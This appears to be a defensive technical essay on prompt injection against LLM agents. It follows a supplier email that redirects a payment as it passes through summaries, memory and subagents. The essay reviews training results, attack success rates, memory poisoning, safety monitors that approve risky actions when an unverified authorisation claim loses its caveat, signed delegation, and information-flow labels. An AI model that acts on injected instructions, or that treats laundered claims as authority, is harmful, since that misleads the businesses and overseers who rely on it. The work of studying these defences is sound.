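Training can make models give more weight to the marked role. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to follow the Model Spec's ranking of instructions by source. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with those above it. During training, a second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5 Mini violate this ranking, and a program checked whether GPT-5 Mini had followed it.

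Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's own prompt injection test, it rose from 44% to 100%, but on a public one it rose only from 88% to 91%. The model became somewhat less useful for ordinary tasks, as evaluators preferred it to OpenAI's older o1 in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

Newer models do better still. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool results achieved the attacker's goal 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and that Sonnet 5 was more resistant than Sonnet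 4.6.

These improvements are large, and an agent built on a recent model is much safer than the 2025 experiments suggest. But this kind of training teaches a model to respect the role assigned to a message, which doesn't help if an application has pasted a supplier's email into a user message. None of these results measures what a model does when the role is wrong or missing.

The tests also can't cover every setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

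### When an attacker can try again

A low failure rate offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack their models, with bounties for success.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with a second model checking replies | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

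If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At Sol's rate of 3.77%, an attacker who sent the accounts assistant twenty emails would have a 54% chance of at least one success. This figure is probably an overestimate for an attacker who repeats similar attempts, because some tasks are easy to break and others almost impossible.

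Results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February, show how much the setting matters. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, twenty would almost always have been enough. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

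An attacker that learns from its failures can do better than one that repeats the same attack. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of their improved GPT-5 Mini, and the attacker's success rate gradually rose. It rose more slowly when a second model checked the replies.

The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and how much one success would cost. At 0.05% per attempt, twenty emails would have about a 1% chance of producing a false payment, which might be acceptable for a £20 invoice but not for a £200,000 one. For the larger payment, the company could set the payment tool to require the finance director's signed approval, which an attacker can't obtain by rewording an email.

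## How origin is lost through summaries, memory and subagents

A signed approval protects a payment only if the payment tool can match the signature to the request it receives. Several models may rewrite a request before it reaches the tool. Rewriting can also make low-trust content appear to come from a more trusted source, which is called provenance laundering. Ordinary summarising can have this effect even without an attacker.

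### From an email to a payment request

Suppose a supplier emails the company to say that invoice 118 is approved and the money should go to a new account ending in 41. The accounts assistant reads the email during a long session and saves a note. A week later, it asks a subagent to check the payment. The table shows one way the text could change.

| Step | Text at this step | What the step drops |
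|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The supplier's email, with its sender and date | Nothing yet, though the message's role shows only that a tool returned it |
| Summary | "Supplier says invoice 118 is approved, wants payment to new account ending 41" | The sender's address, the exact wording and the marker for tool output |
| Memory entry | "Invoice 118 approved, pay account ending 41" | The supplier, and the fact that the account is new |
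| Subagent's brief | "Check that invoice 118 is ready to pay to the approved account ending 41" | The fact that the text came from a note |
| Returned answer | "Confirmed: invoice 118 is approved for payment to account ending 41" | The fact that the subagent had only its brief to go on |

The subagent's answer returns to the main agent as a tool result, as the email did, but it now looks like the outcome of a check. Each edit is one that a careful person might make to shorten a note. The memory entry does the most damage because it drops "supplier says", the only words that marked the approval as a claim. The email is still in the mailbox, but nothing in the brief would lead the subagent to look for it.

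### Summaries keep the task and drop the limits

Compaction often drops limits on what an agent may do. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that anything a summary leaves out cannot reach the model later in the session. In tests from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), coding agents started with three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped exclusions ("don't touch X") and instructions about how to work far more often than descriptions of what to build. So "pay invoice 118" would probably last longer than "never pay a new account without asking me". Models with very long contexts scored about the same on their tasks whether compaction came early or late, so a company that counts only completed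 tasks could miss the loss.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a worse result from another set of tests, in which compaction kept 17% of users' constraints on average. Copying the constraints into a separate list preserved most of them. Agents that replaced old tool results with placeholders, without rewriting anything, solved as many coding problems as agents that summarised, and cost less. For the accounts assistant, a placeholder could hold the email's identifier, so the assistant would have to reopen the original and would see who sent it.

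Summarising can also mix up who said what. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes a flaw in coding-agent software that pastes the conversation into the summariser's prompt without neutralising role markers inside untrusted tool output. If a supplier typed a fake marker for the user's turn into an email, the summariser might attribute the next sentence to the user.

The summarising model may add content of its own to a summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction, an agent can't distinguish a plan this model wrote from a fact the agent observed. The proposed fix checks each summary entry against the history and removes those without support. It would catch an invented approval, but the supplier's claim might survive because the email does contain it.

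*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites an OpenAI report on a related problem, "self-generated prompt injections" in compaction summaries. It also cites a Codex code change that attributes summaries to the assistant in certain transcripts. This is more accurate than attributing them to the user, but it doesn't show which sentences came from a supplier's email.

### Claims with no status pass as verified

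If "supplier says" disappears, a later check might still stop the payment. In some systems, that check is a safety monitor, a model that approves or refuses another agent's actions. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested whether monitors notice that a claim of authorisation has lost its caveat.

The test had 16 safe actions and 40 risky ones that would be legitimate with real authorisation, such as approving a $9,800 supplier invoice with no matching purchase order. Each monitor saw every action under four conditions:

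- No claim of authorisation.
- A claim marked "UNVERIFIED" and attributed to a planning agent.
- The bare statement "this action is authorized".
- The same statement marked "VERIFIED".

The table shows average approval of the risky actions for five of the eleven monitors.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | No status | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
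| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The claim of authorisation with no status is closest to the unsigned note. The monitors treated it almost exactly like a verified claim, with a difference of at most six percentage points for any monitor, so their default trust was close to its maximum.

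Removing the warning that a claim was unverified raised approval from 9% to 98% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 5% to 60% on Llama-3.1-8B. The warning had little effect on other monitors. Qwen2.5-3B approved almost nothing without a claim and almost everything with one, even when the claim was marked as unverified.

In a separate test of wording, naming a claim's source was no substitute for stating clearly whether the claim was verified. Qwen2.5-14B's approval rate was 16% when the claim was labeled "UNVERIFIED" and 87% when it was labeled "requester-reported". An explicit warning reduced approval to zero for all three monitors in the test. "Supplier says" might therefore be too weak a caveat even if every rewrite kept it.

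The marker also cut Llama-3.1-8B's approval of safe actions from 70% to 40%. It seems to have made the monitors more cautious in general, without helping them distinguish requests that needed authorisation from those that didn't.

Most of these monitors are small models from 2024, and today's best models may do better. But the largest change was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the eleven, so age alone doesn't explain the result.

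### How often ordinary steps remove the warning

Hu also measured how often summaries and memory notes lose the unverified status without an attack. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, classified the outputs. Together, five summarisers lost the status outright in 10% to 13% of 60 summaries, and nearly all of these losses came from the smallest model. Memory compressors, which shorten text for storage, lost it in 36% to 90% of notes, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B lost it in none of its 12 summaries but in 90% of its 50 memory notes, so a model that summarises faithfully may still write unsafe memory notes.

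Hu then tested the whole chain, in which a proposed action passed through a summariser and a memory compressor before reaching a monitor. With the marker intact, the three monitors tested approved at most 5% of risky actions. After the chain, they approved between 57% and 81%. Their refusals of safe requests fell from between 47% and 100% to zero.

The obvious repairs helped only in part:

- **A better summariser.** The wording of the caveat survived in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but risky approval fell by only about ten points, to 48% and 43% on the two monitors tested. The summaries often stated the authorisation first and left the caveat until the end.
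- **Putting the warning back.** Adding a tag to the end of notes that had lost their status cut risky approval by 15 to 27 points, but it remained between 41% and 69%.
- **Instructing the monitor.** A rule that only verified authorisation counts removed the effect on two Qwen models. It made the effect larger on a smaller Qwen model, and it led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many safe requests whose authorisation was marked as verified.
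- **A structured field.** Qwen2.5-7B preserved the status in at least 85% of cases when it was in a JSON field and at most 25% when it was in prose. Llama-3.1-8B did the reverse, preserving 10% of the fields and all of the prose.

An "origin" field in a notes file is therefore reliable only if ordinary software copies it from step to step, because a model that rewrites the note may drop the field too. Hu recommends that software carry the status separately and that the monitor read it directly, but did not build such a system.

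### Memories that look like the user's own history

An attacker can exploit the same loss of origin. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, tested agents that read outside material during one task, saved a memory of it, and retrieved the memory during a later task. In one example, a web page told the agent to resume a certain workflow in future, and the saved memory described that workflow as the user's.

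The researchers measured how often the agent carried out the attacker's action and how often the memory presented outside material as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools, memories written by a small Qwen model led to the attacker's action in only 8% of cases, but 99% of the memories laundered their source in this way. When a larger Qwen model wrote the memories for the same scenarios, all of them laundered their source and the attack succeeded in 49% of cases. A developer who measured only harmful actions might judge the first system fairly safe, even though its memory was filling with outsiders' requests that appeared to come from the user.

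Filters that look for suspicious text are a poor defence, because the rewriting removes that text. In the main comparison by Xu and colleagues, a filter for typical injection phrases was no better than no defence. Asking the model to mention sources in its memories didn't help either. In one test, attack success was 87% with ordinary memories and 97% when memories included source descriptions but had no other protection.

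The models that wrote these memories date from 2023 and 2024, but other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, memories gained authority that their sources lacked. Storing an authority label with each memory stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1. Attacks that disguised their origin succeeded 68% of the time against agents with no defence. They used three routes: the agent's own summary, a trusted tool that repeated the attacker's text, and several planted items that seemed to confirm one another. In a related test that varied the attack's wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attacker's action in at most 10% of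 cases, compared with up to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Origin is lost partly because many memory systems store everything as plain text. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores factual claims separately from the original passages and requires each claim to link to the passages that support it. The system scored 48.3 on a benchmark of questions about long conversations, compared with 40.7 for the next best. The test did not involve actions, and a link to the supplier's email would not by itself stop a payment. But the assistant or a person could use the link to see that the only evidence of approval came from the supplier.

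### Letting the weakest source decide

Xu and colleagues propose software that records the source of each memory and checks it before the agent acts. It ranks sources from least to most trusted:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

A claim in a memory can have no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority of each supporting source)

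If a summary combines a supplier's email with the user's own records, a payment that relies on the email has only "external" authority unless a recorded event, such as a confirmation by the user, covers the same person, target, type of risk and scope. The model that writes the memory cannot change the memory's trust level, even by adding the words "user-confirmed".

The software then compares this authority with the risk of the action.

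| Action | Least trusted source that can support it |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | External |
| Navigating, such as opening a saved workflow | User history |
| Sending, deleting, paying or changing a password | User-confirmed |

Content of unknown origin ranks below external content in trust, so a note with no recorded origin can't justify even a search. This is stricter than the accounts assistant needs, but the user can still ask for the search directly.

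The software must also work out which memory an action depends on. For a payment, it would look for memories that mention the same account. A confirmed memory about a different account doesn't count. If the match is ambiguous, the software goes by the trust level of the least trusted candidate.

With complete and accurate records, this system stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action in the main tests. Only the legitimate actions came with recorded confirmations, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software applies its rule correctly. The tests with damaged records are more informative.

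### Missing records and forged ones

For these tests, Xu and colleagues used 726 scenarios made from recorded AgentDojo runs, of which 629 were attacks and 97 were legitimate actions. They removed or falsified some of the records and counted how many actions were allowed.

| Damage to the records | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Provenance missing from 10% | 0% | 89% |
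| Provenance missing from 20% | 0% | 81% |
| Confirmations forged in 10% | 9% | 100% |
| Risky actions labelled as read-only in 10% | 11% | 100% |

Because the system fails closed, missing provenance let no attacks through, but it blocked legitimate actions roughly in proportion to the number of missing records. Forged confirmations let through a share of attacks nearly equal to the share of confirmations that were forged. Falsely labelling 10% of the sources as user history let no attacks through, because the risky actions also needed a confirmation. A company with limited time should therefore secure its confirmations before it fills gaps in old provenance records.

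The user can unblock an action by confirming it. In 50 separate cases where an action lacked support, one confirmation from the user for the same target was enough. If the accounts assistant makes forty payments a day and 20% of its provenance records are missing, it would ask about eight extra questions a day. This is tolerable if somebody is there to answer, but not if the assistant works overnight. The tests did not include attacks that trick the user into giving a real confirmation.

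Some systems try to trace a memory back to its source after saving it, for example by asking a model which earlier text it came from. These systems need a default for when the answer is unclear. Louck compared two such defaults on three models, along with a system that records the origin when it first saves the memory.

| Rule | Attacks through the agent's own summary | Attacks through a trusted tool | Legitimate actions with unclear tracing allowed |
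|---|---|---|---|
| Allow if tracing is unclear | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| Refuse if tracing is unclear | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Use the origin recorded at the time of saving | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Refusing stopped the attacks that went through a summary, but it also blocked every legitimate action in this group. It did not stop attacks through a trusted tool, because tracing gave those a clear but incorrect origin.

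The third rule did best, but it works by preventing origin from becoming unknown. It assumes that the software correctly labels every item on arrival, according to the channel it came through. Anything from an unrecognised channel counts as untrusted. The rule can't help with notes the assistant saved before the system was installed, so the company still needs a default for those.

Louck's system allows an untrusted item to influence a payment if two independent trusted sources support the same value, or if the user authorises that exact action. For the supplier's new account, the sources might be the company's supplier register and the bank. But confirming that the account belongs to the supplier doesn't show that anybody approved invoice 118, so the company would need to require separate evidence of approval.

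### When a subagent's opinion becomes evidence

Agent software often passes the subagent's answer, "Confirmed: invoice 118 is approved", to the main agent in a tool message, the same slot it uses for the result of a database query. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a weakly supported statement passes through a trusted interface and gains a higher standing without any added evidence or valid reasoning.

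They propose sorting tools into classes. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the outside world. A computation, such as sorting a list, transforms observations in a fixed way. A generator, such as a language model, produces new statements, which the system should never count as observations. Under this scheme, the subagent's "confirmed" adds no evidence to the note it started from, however capable its model is.

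Romanchuk and Bondar also offer a proof that such circular support is inevitable under three assumptions:

- The system treats statements by agents and results from tools as the same kind of thing.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation.
- Model-written statements can affect how much it trusts other statements.

In the proof, one model makes a claim and a second model, wrapped in a tool, comments on it. The system counts the comment as an observation and uses it to judge the claim. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how often real systems make bad decisions this way. It does show that a stronger second model wouldn't remove the circularity, because the fault is in how the system classifies the comment.

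The classes identify the kind of tool that returned the content, but the accounts assistant's system also needs to know who wrote it. A mailbox tool is an observer, and it can correctly report that an email contains the words "invoice 118 is approved" even if nobody approved the invoice. A subagent can also add real evidence, for example by finding the finance director's message. Its answer should then link to the message so that the payment tool can check it directly.

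### How claims change between agents

A subagent may also alter the claim it receives. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims from a fact-checking dataset through five models in a row. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. Each model had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although it could not verify anything.

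When the same model handled all five stages, 63% of the final versions still meant the same as the original. With five different models, only 31% did, and 21% contradicted the original claim. Much of the change in the mixed chain happened at the fourth stage, where a Mistral model reduced the share that kept the original meaning from 79% to 42%. The models always ran in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether mixing models is itself harmful.

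Cao and Dou then gave each model a record of the claim's source, evidence, support status and history. At the end, 97% of claims in the same-model chains and 96% in the mixed chain kept their meaning. The record may not explain all of this large improvement, because the models also had to return the claim in a separate field of a structured reply, which may have encouraged them to copy it word for word. The researchers did not test that format without the record.

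At the Mistral stage, only 64.6% of outputs reproduced the record completely, although 95.8% kept the claim's meaning. The next model scored 99.9%, but the test compared each output only with the record the model had just received, so this doesn't mean the record survived the whole chain. An accurate sentence about invoice 118 could still reach the payment subagent without its warning.

The five models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably copy more accurately. But ordinary software can easily copy a record, so there is little reason to leave it to a model of any size.

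### How signed delegation works

When the main agent gives the payment subagent a task, it also passes on some of the user's authority. A program can record and check that authority much more reliably than it can judge the wording of a brief. In Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, the checks happen at a gateway between the agents and their tools, which the models can't bypass. For the accounts assistant, they would work as follows:

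1. The accounts clerk starts the task. Software outside the model creates an "authorisation envelope" with the clerk's identity, the purpose of the task, the permitted resources, actions and types of data, and any forbidden combinations of actions. It also sets budgets, such as a maximum number of irreversible actions, and signs the envelope so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
2. The main agent hands part of the task to the subagent. The gateway works out what both the envelope and the subagent's role allow, then signs a narrower envelope for the subagent.
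3. The subagent asks to make a payment. The gateway checks the signature, the subagent's identity, its remaining budget, the declared purpose and what the agents have already done in the session. If any of this is missing or the gateway can't verify it, the gateway refuses.
4. If the payment's potential impact is above a set threshold, the gateway also requires an approval token. The token works once and only for the exact action, target and details that the person approved.
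5. The gateway records the decision before the payment runs. If it can't reach the log, it refuses the payment.

The narrowing in the second step has a simple definition. Let *R* be the permitted resources, *A* the actions, *D* the types of data and *X* the forbidden combinations. When the gateway combines the parent's permissions (1) with those of the subagent's role (2), the result is:

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

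The subagent keeps only the permissions that appear in both sets and inherits every prohibition from either. If the clerk's task covers supplier payments and the subagent's role covers suppliers and payroll, the subagent can pay only suppliers. Whatever earlier agents have used also counts against its budget. Muruaga proves that under these rules, the resources an agent can affect never increase from one handover to the next.

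OAuth can record a chain of who acted for whom, but it doesn't calculate narrower permissions at each step. Narrower permissions would probably have helped with adk-bot, a public-facing Google agent whose comments could call more powerful agents. An envelope that allowed adk-bot only to label and comment on proposals would have given it no authority to pass on.

### Why a valid signature doesn't show what influenced a request

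The signatures prove that the clerk's task gave the main agent certain permissions and that the subagent received some of them. If the subagent then asks to pay £480 to the account ending 41, the signatures are equally valid whether the account number came from the company's records or from the supplier's email. This is because the clerk's envelope existed before the assistant read the email, and the gateway's later signatures cover the permissions but not the reasons for using them.

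Muruaga's tests reflect this limit. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which required a forbidden combination of actions. Of 510 attacks meant to do direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded, because each used a single action that the agent had permission to take. Muruaga leaves it to other tools to check the details of a permitted action, such as which account to pay.

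In a simulated bank, the gateway cut the success rate of money-transfer attacks from 75% to zero by forbidding certain pairs of actions. But it lifts the ban on a pair if the task's declared purpose explicitly allows both actions. The accounts assistant might therefore not benefit, because its job is to read invoices and then pay them.

The approval token comes closest to solving the problem, since a token for one account won't work for another. But the finance director still has to decide whether to issue it. If the approval screen shows the subagent's answer, "invoice 118 is approved for payment to account ending 41", the director may reasonably assume that a colleague has checked the account. The screen would need to show that the account number came from a supplier's email, but the gateway can't provide that information unless other software has tracked the number since the email arrived.

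## How information-flow control derives permission from origin

Information-flow control provides the tracking that the approval screen would need. Software labels each piece of data when it arrives, carries the label through every later step and checks it before an action. If the supplier's email arrives as untrusted, the account number in it is still untrusted when it reaches the payment tool, however many times it was summarized or passed between subagents. No model has to judge whether the text looks suspicious. But the result depends on the accuracy of the initial labels, and the software uses a default when nobody has supplied one.

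### How labels combine

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) describes a system by its classes of information and a rule for which classes may flow into which. For example, public information may flow into a secret file, but secret information may not flow into a public file. Flow means any effect on the value of the receiving data, not only copying.

If information may flow from class A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C. Otherwise, a program could get around a ban on that flow by sending the information through B. Any two classes also need a join, which is the least restrictive class that information from both may flow into. If the number of classes is finite and there is a lowest class, these conditions make the classes a lattice.

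For integrity, Costa and colleagues write T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. The join, written ⊔, works as follows:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

A result is no more trusted than its least trusted input, and no less private than its most private input. One label can record both trust and confidentiality. Joining (trusted, private) with (untrusted, public) gives (untrusted, private), which is more restrictive than either original label.

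A confidentiality label can also be a list of the people who may read the data. The join of two labels keeps only the names on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that has read one email shared by Alex and Priya and another shared by Alex and Marco. Only Alex may receive a reply based on both, so the assistant must not send Priya's sales figures to Marco without asking.

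For integrity, the set lists everyone who may have written the data, and the join merges the lists. This form suits data of unknown origin because, if nobody recorded who wrote a note, its label can name everyone who could have written to the file. For the accounts assistant's notes, that includes anyone who can email the company.

The best-known integrity rules come from Biba, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Under one of them, the low-water-mark policy, a program's integrity level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. If *s* is the program, *o* is what it reads and *il* is the integrity level, then:

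new *il*(*s*) = min(*il*(*s*), *il*(*o*))

The program may then change only objects at or below its new level. A higher level means more trust here, so taking the minimum has the same effect as Costa and colleagues' join.

The report proves that when information passes from one object to another through any chain of programs, the last object cannot have a higher integrity level than the first. If an email becomes a summary, then a memory and then a subagent's brief, the brief cannot be trusted more than the email. This would rule out provenance laundering, but the proof assumes that every step enforces the policy. If a single notes tool saves text without its label, the guarantee no longer holds.

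MITRE conceded that the low-water mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can lose the right to change the files it needs by reading something less trusted, and the only remedy is to restart it. An accounts assistant under this policy could open one supplier's email and be unable to pay anybody for the rest of the session. The version usually called the Biba model keeps each program's level fixed and forbids it to read anything less trusted, which makes it unsuitable for an agent whose job is reading email. Much of the recent work on agents is an attempt to keep the low-water mark's protection without leaving the agent unable to act.

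### One issue report, three runs

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug in issue 52 of a public software project, where anyone can file an issue. The agent has one tool for reading issues and another for writing files. The file-writing tool does not run if the context is untrusted. The table shows what happens when the issue-reading tool is labeled correctly and when its developer forgot to label it.

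| | Labelled untrusted | No label, default trusted | No label, default untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's task | T | T | T |
| Text of issue 52 | U | T | U |
| Context after reading | T ⊔ U = U | T ⊔ T = T | T ⊔ U = U |
| File-writing tool | Blocked | Runs | Blocked |

The software calculates the join correctly every time, but with the trusted default it starts from a false premise, so the agent will write whatever the text of issue 52 leads it to write, including a back door.

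That run looks normal because the policy check passed and the log shows a trusted context. With the trusted default, a developer who tries the agent on ordinary bug reports will see it fix them. With the untrusted default, the agent will refuse with an error message, and the developer will have to find out why. Ordinary testing therefore favours the trusted default, even though it is unsafe.

The untrusted default can also block actions needlessly. If the unlabelled tool only returned the date, the agent would still be unable to write files until somebody labelled the tool.

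### Why one wrong label is enough

Labels that are too generous and labels that are too strict have different effects because the system labels a context with the join of its inputs' labels. Let *t*(*x*) be the label that an input *x* should have and *a*(*x*) the label the system gives it. If the system is never too generous, then *t*(*x*) ⊑ *a*(*x*) for every input, and the join of the correct labels is no more restrictive than the join of the assigned ones. So whenever the system labels the context trusted, every input really was trusted. Labels that are too strict don't break this guarantee, but they block useful work.

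A single overly generous label can make the system treat a context as trusted when it contains an attacker's text. This can happen, for example, if the system labels issue 52 T (trusted) when the correct label is U (untrusted). Developers have more chances to make this mistake when an agent has many tools. If an agent has fifty tools and developers have an independent 1% chance of forgetting to label each one, the chance that at least one tool has no label is about 40%.

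A permissive default can also appear without anyone choosing it. Denning defines the join of an empty set of classes as the lowest class. This makes sense for a constant, because putting the number 99 into a variable reveals nothing about other data, as Denning and Denning (1977) explain in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*. But if an agent's software computes each label by joining the labels of the recorded sources, a note whose record was lost would have an empty list of sources, just as a constant does, and the software would label it trusted and public. To avoid this, the software needs to record "no sources" and "sources unknown" as different values.

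*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts the labels, and the software that carries them, as part of what a system has to trust. They come from several places, and each can be wrong:

- **The location of the data.** Microsoft and GitHub label files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. An employee might still paste a customer's bug report into a private repository.
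- **A tool's description of itself.** Microsoft suggests inferring labels for unlabelled MCP tools from their annotations, by treating results as untrusted if the tool deals with the outside world. The server's developer writes those annotations, so a careless or dishonest one could avoid the label.
- **A language model's opinion.** *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) explores having a model label tools from their descriptions. In one of its examples, a tool that reads notes gets a low integrity label because nobody trusted has reviewed the notes. That is sensible, but it is still a guess, and the strict check that follows inherits any error in it.

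Labelling can go wrong within a single record too. One test task for FIDES asked an agent to change the user's bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues had labelled as untrusted the fields that the benchmark's attacks used, including the transaction's subject line but not its amount. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, all in a trusted context. The bank's record of the amount was presumably accurate, but the sender chooses the amount, so if strangers can send money to the account, they could trigger the password change. An integrity label has to reflect both who could have chosen a value and whether it was recorded accurately.

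### What a separate "unknown" level adds

A system with only two integrity levels and a strict default, such as FIDES, gives an unsigned note the same label as a stranger's email. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. Results from a tool that nobody has labelled are unknown, which is not a level between trusted and suspicious (the paper's word for untrusted). The software keeps a label for everything it has established and a list of sources it has not yet resolved.

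In the issue 52 example, the established label would stay trusted after the agent read the issue, and the issue tool would go on the unresolved list. The agent could keep searching and reading, because those tools don't depend on integrity. The file-writing tool does, so when the agent calls it, the software looks for a registered procedure, called a cast, that can give the issue a real label. One cast might check whether the issue's author is a maintainer of the project. If so, the issue becomes trusted and the agent can write the file. If the author is a stranger, no suitable cast exists, or the cast fails, the software blocks the call.

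When deciding whether to allow an action, the system treats an unknown origin like an untrusted one unless it can find out more. The third level lets the system postpone the question of trust until the answer matters, and sometimes answer it, without making the system stricter. The system can also report a missing label in the error message, which helps a company that is adding labels to hundreds of existing tools one at a time.

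The risk is that a cast could pass untrusted data off as trusted, as a text classifier would if it declared every harmless-looking note trusted. Each cast therefore has a preset limit on how much trust it can give. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no cast can raise a label already established. They also prove that, if no cast ever returns a label more generous than the correct one, the system allows only actions it would have allowed had every tool been labelled from the start. This is the same condition as before, applied to casts instead of tools.

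Another option is to rank data of unknown origin lowest, below a stranger's email, as Xu and colleagues do for agents' memories. This is simpler, but data that loses its record of origin can become less useful than if it were known to come from the least trusted person who could have written it.

### How FIDES keeps the context trusted

FIDES, the research system behind the security feature in Microsoft's Agent Framework, is mostly a way to stop an agent from tainting its own context. After each message, its planner decides whether to query the language model, call a tool or finish. The planner compares the label of each tool result with the label of the context. It hides a result in a variable only if adding it would make the context more restricted, and it can do this field by field. The language model might therefore see a trusted timestamp next to a placeholder for an email's text.

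The model can use a placeholder as an argument in a tool call without seeing what it stands for. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the latest three emails to a colleague. The model calls the mailbox tool, receives a placeholder for them and passes it to the messaging tool. The emails may contain malicious instructions, but the model chooses the recipient without reading them.

This is why FIDES labels a tool call and each of its arguments separately. A messaging tool can require a trusted decision to send and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message. The payment tool could likewise require a trusted amount and account number but accept an untrusted reference line.

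If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. FIDES passes them to its second model, called the quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer in a new variable with the same label as the emails. An email can still corrupt the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to return an empty one, but it cannot make the agent send the summary to someone else. A company that also needs reliable content has to require trusted arguments, which would block this task.

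Some tasks depend on what the text says. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email asks for a meeting, the planner needs to know whether one does. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Costa and colleagues order these types by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

The label also includes the data's type, so an answer might be labelled "untrusted, yes/no". The answer is still untrusted, but a policy can accept it because one bit can't hold an instruction. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the meeting details into another variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

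*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) allows a subagent that reads untrusted pages to keep its tools, unlike designs that quarantine a model without tools. Reading a page lowers the integrity of the subagent's own computation, and if it later tries to write somewhere that requires more trust, it gets an error. The main agent receives the subagent's result in a labelled wrapper that it cannot open without lowering its own integrity level. This wrapper protects the main agent without a complete ban on tools for the subagent.

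### What FIDES guarantees and what it assumes

Costa and colleagues describe what this kind of tracking can enforce as a combination of explicit secrecy and safety. A safety property is a rule, such as "never pay before approval", that a run breaks at a definite step, so a monitor can stop the run just before it.

Explicit secrecy concerns leaks. Take two versions of a company's data that differ only in their secrets, and apply the same sequence of tool calls to both. If the public data ends up the same in both versions, none of the secrets flowed into it. In symbols, if *g* is the combined effect of the calls, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two versions, then:

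if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

where =ₗ means "equal in everything public". Because the definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of one sequence over another. A stronger property, non-interference, would cover this. Costa and colleagues judge it too restrictive for agents, since it would more or less forbid any public action after the agent had used a tool that can read secrets.

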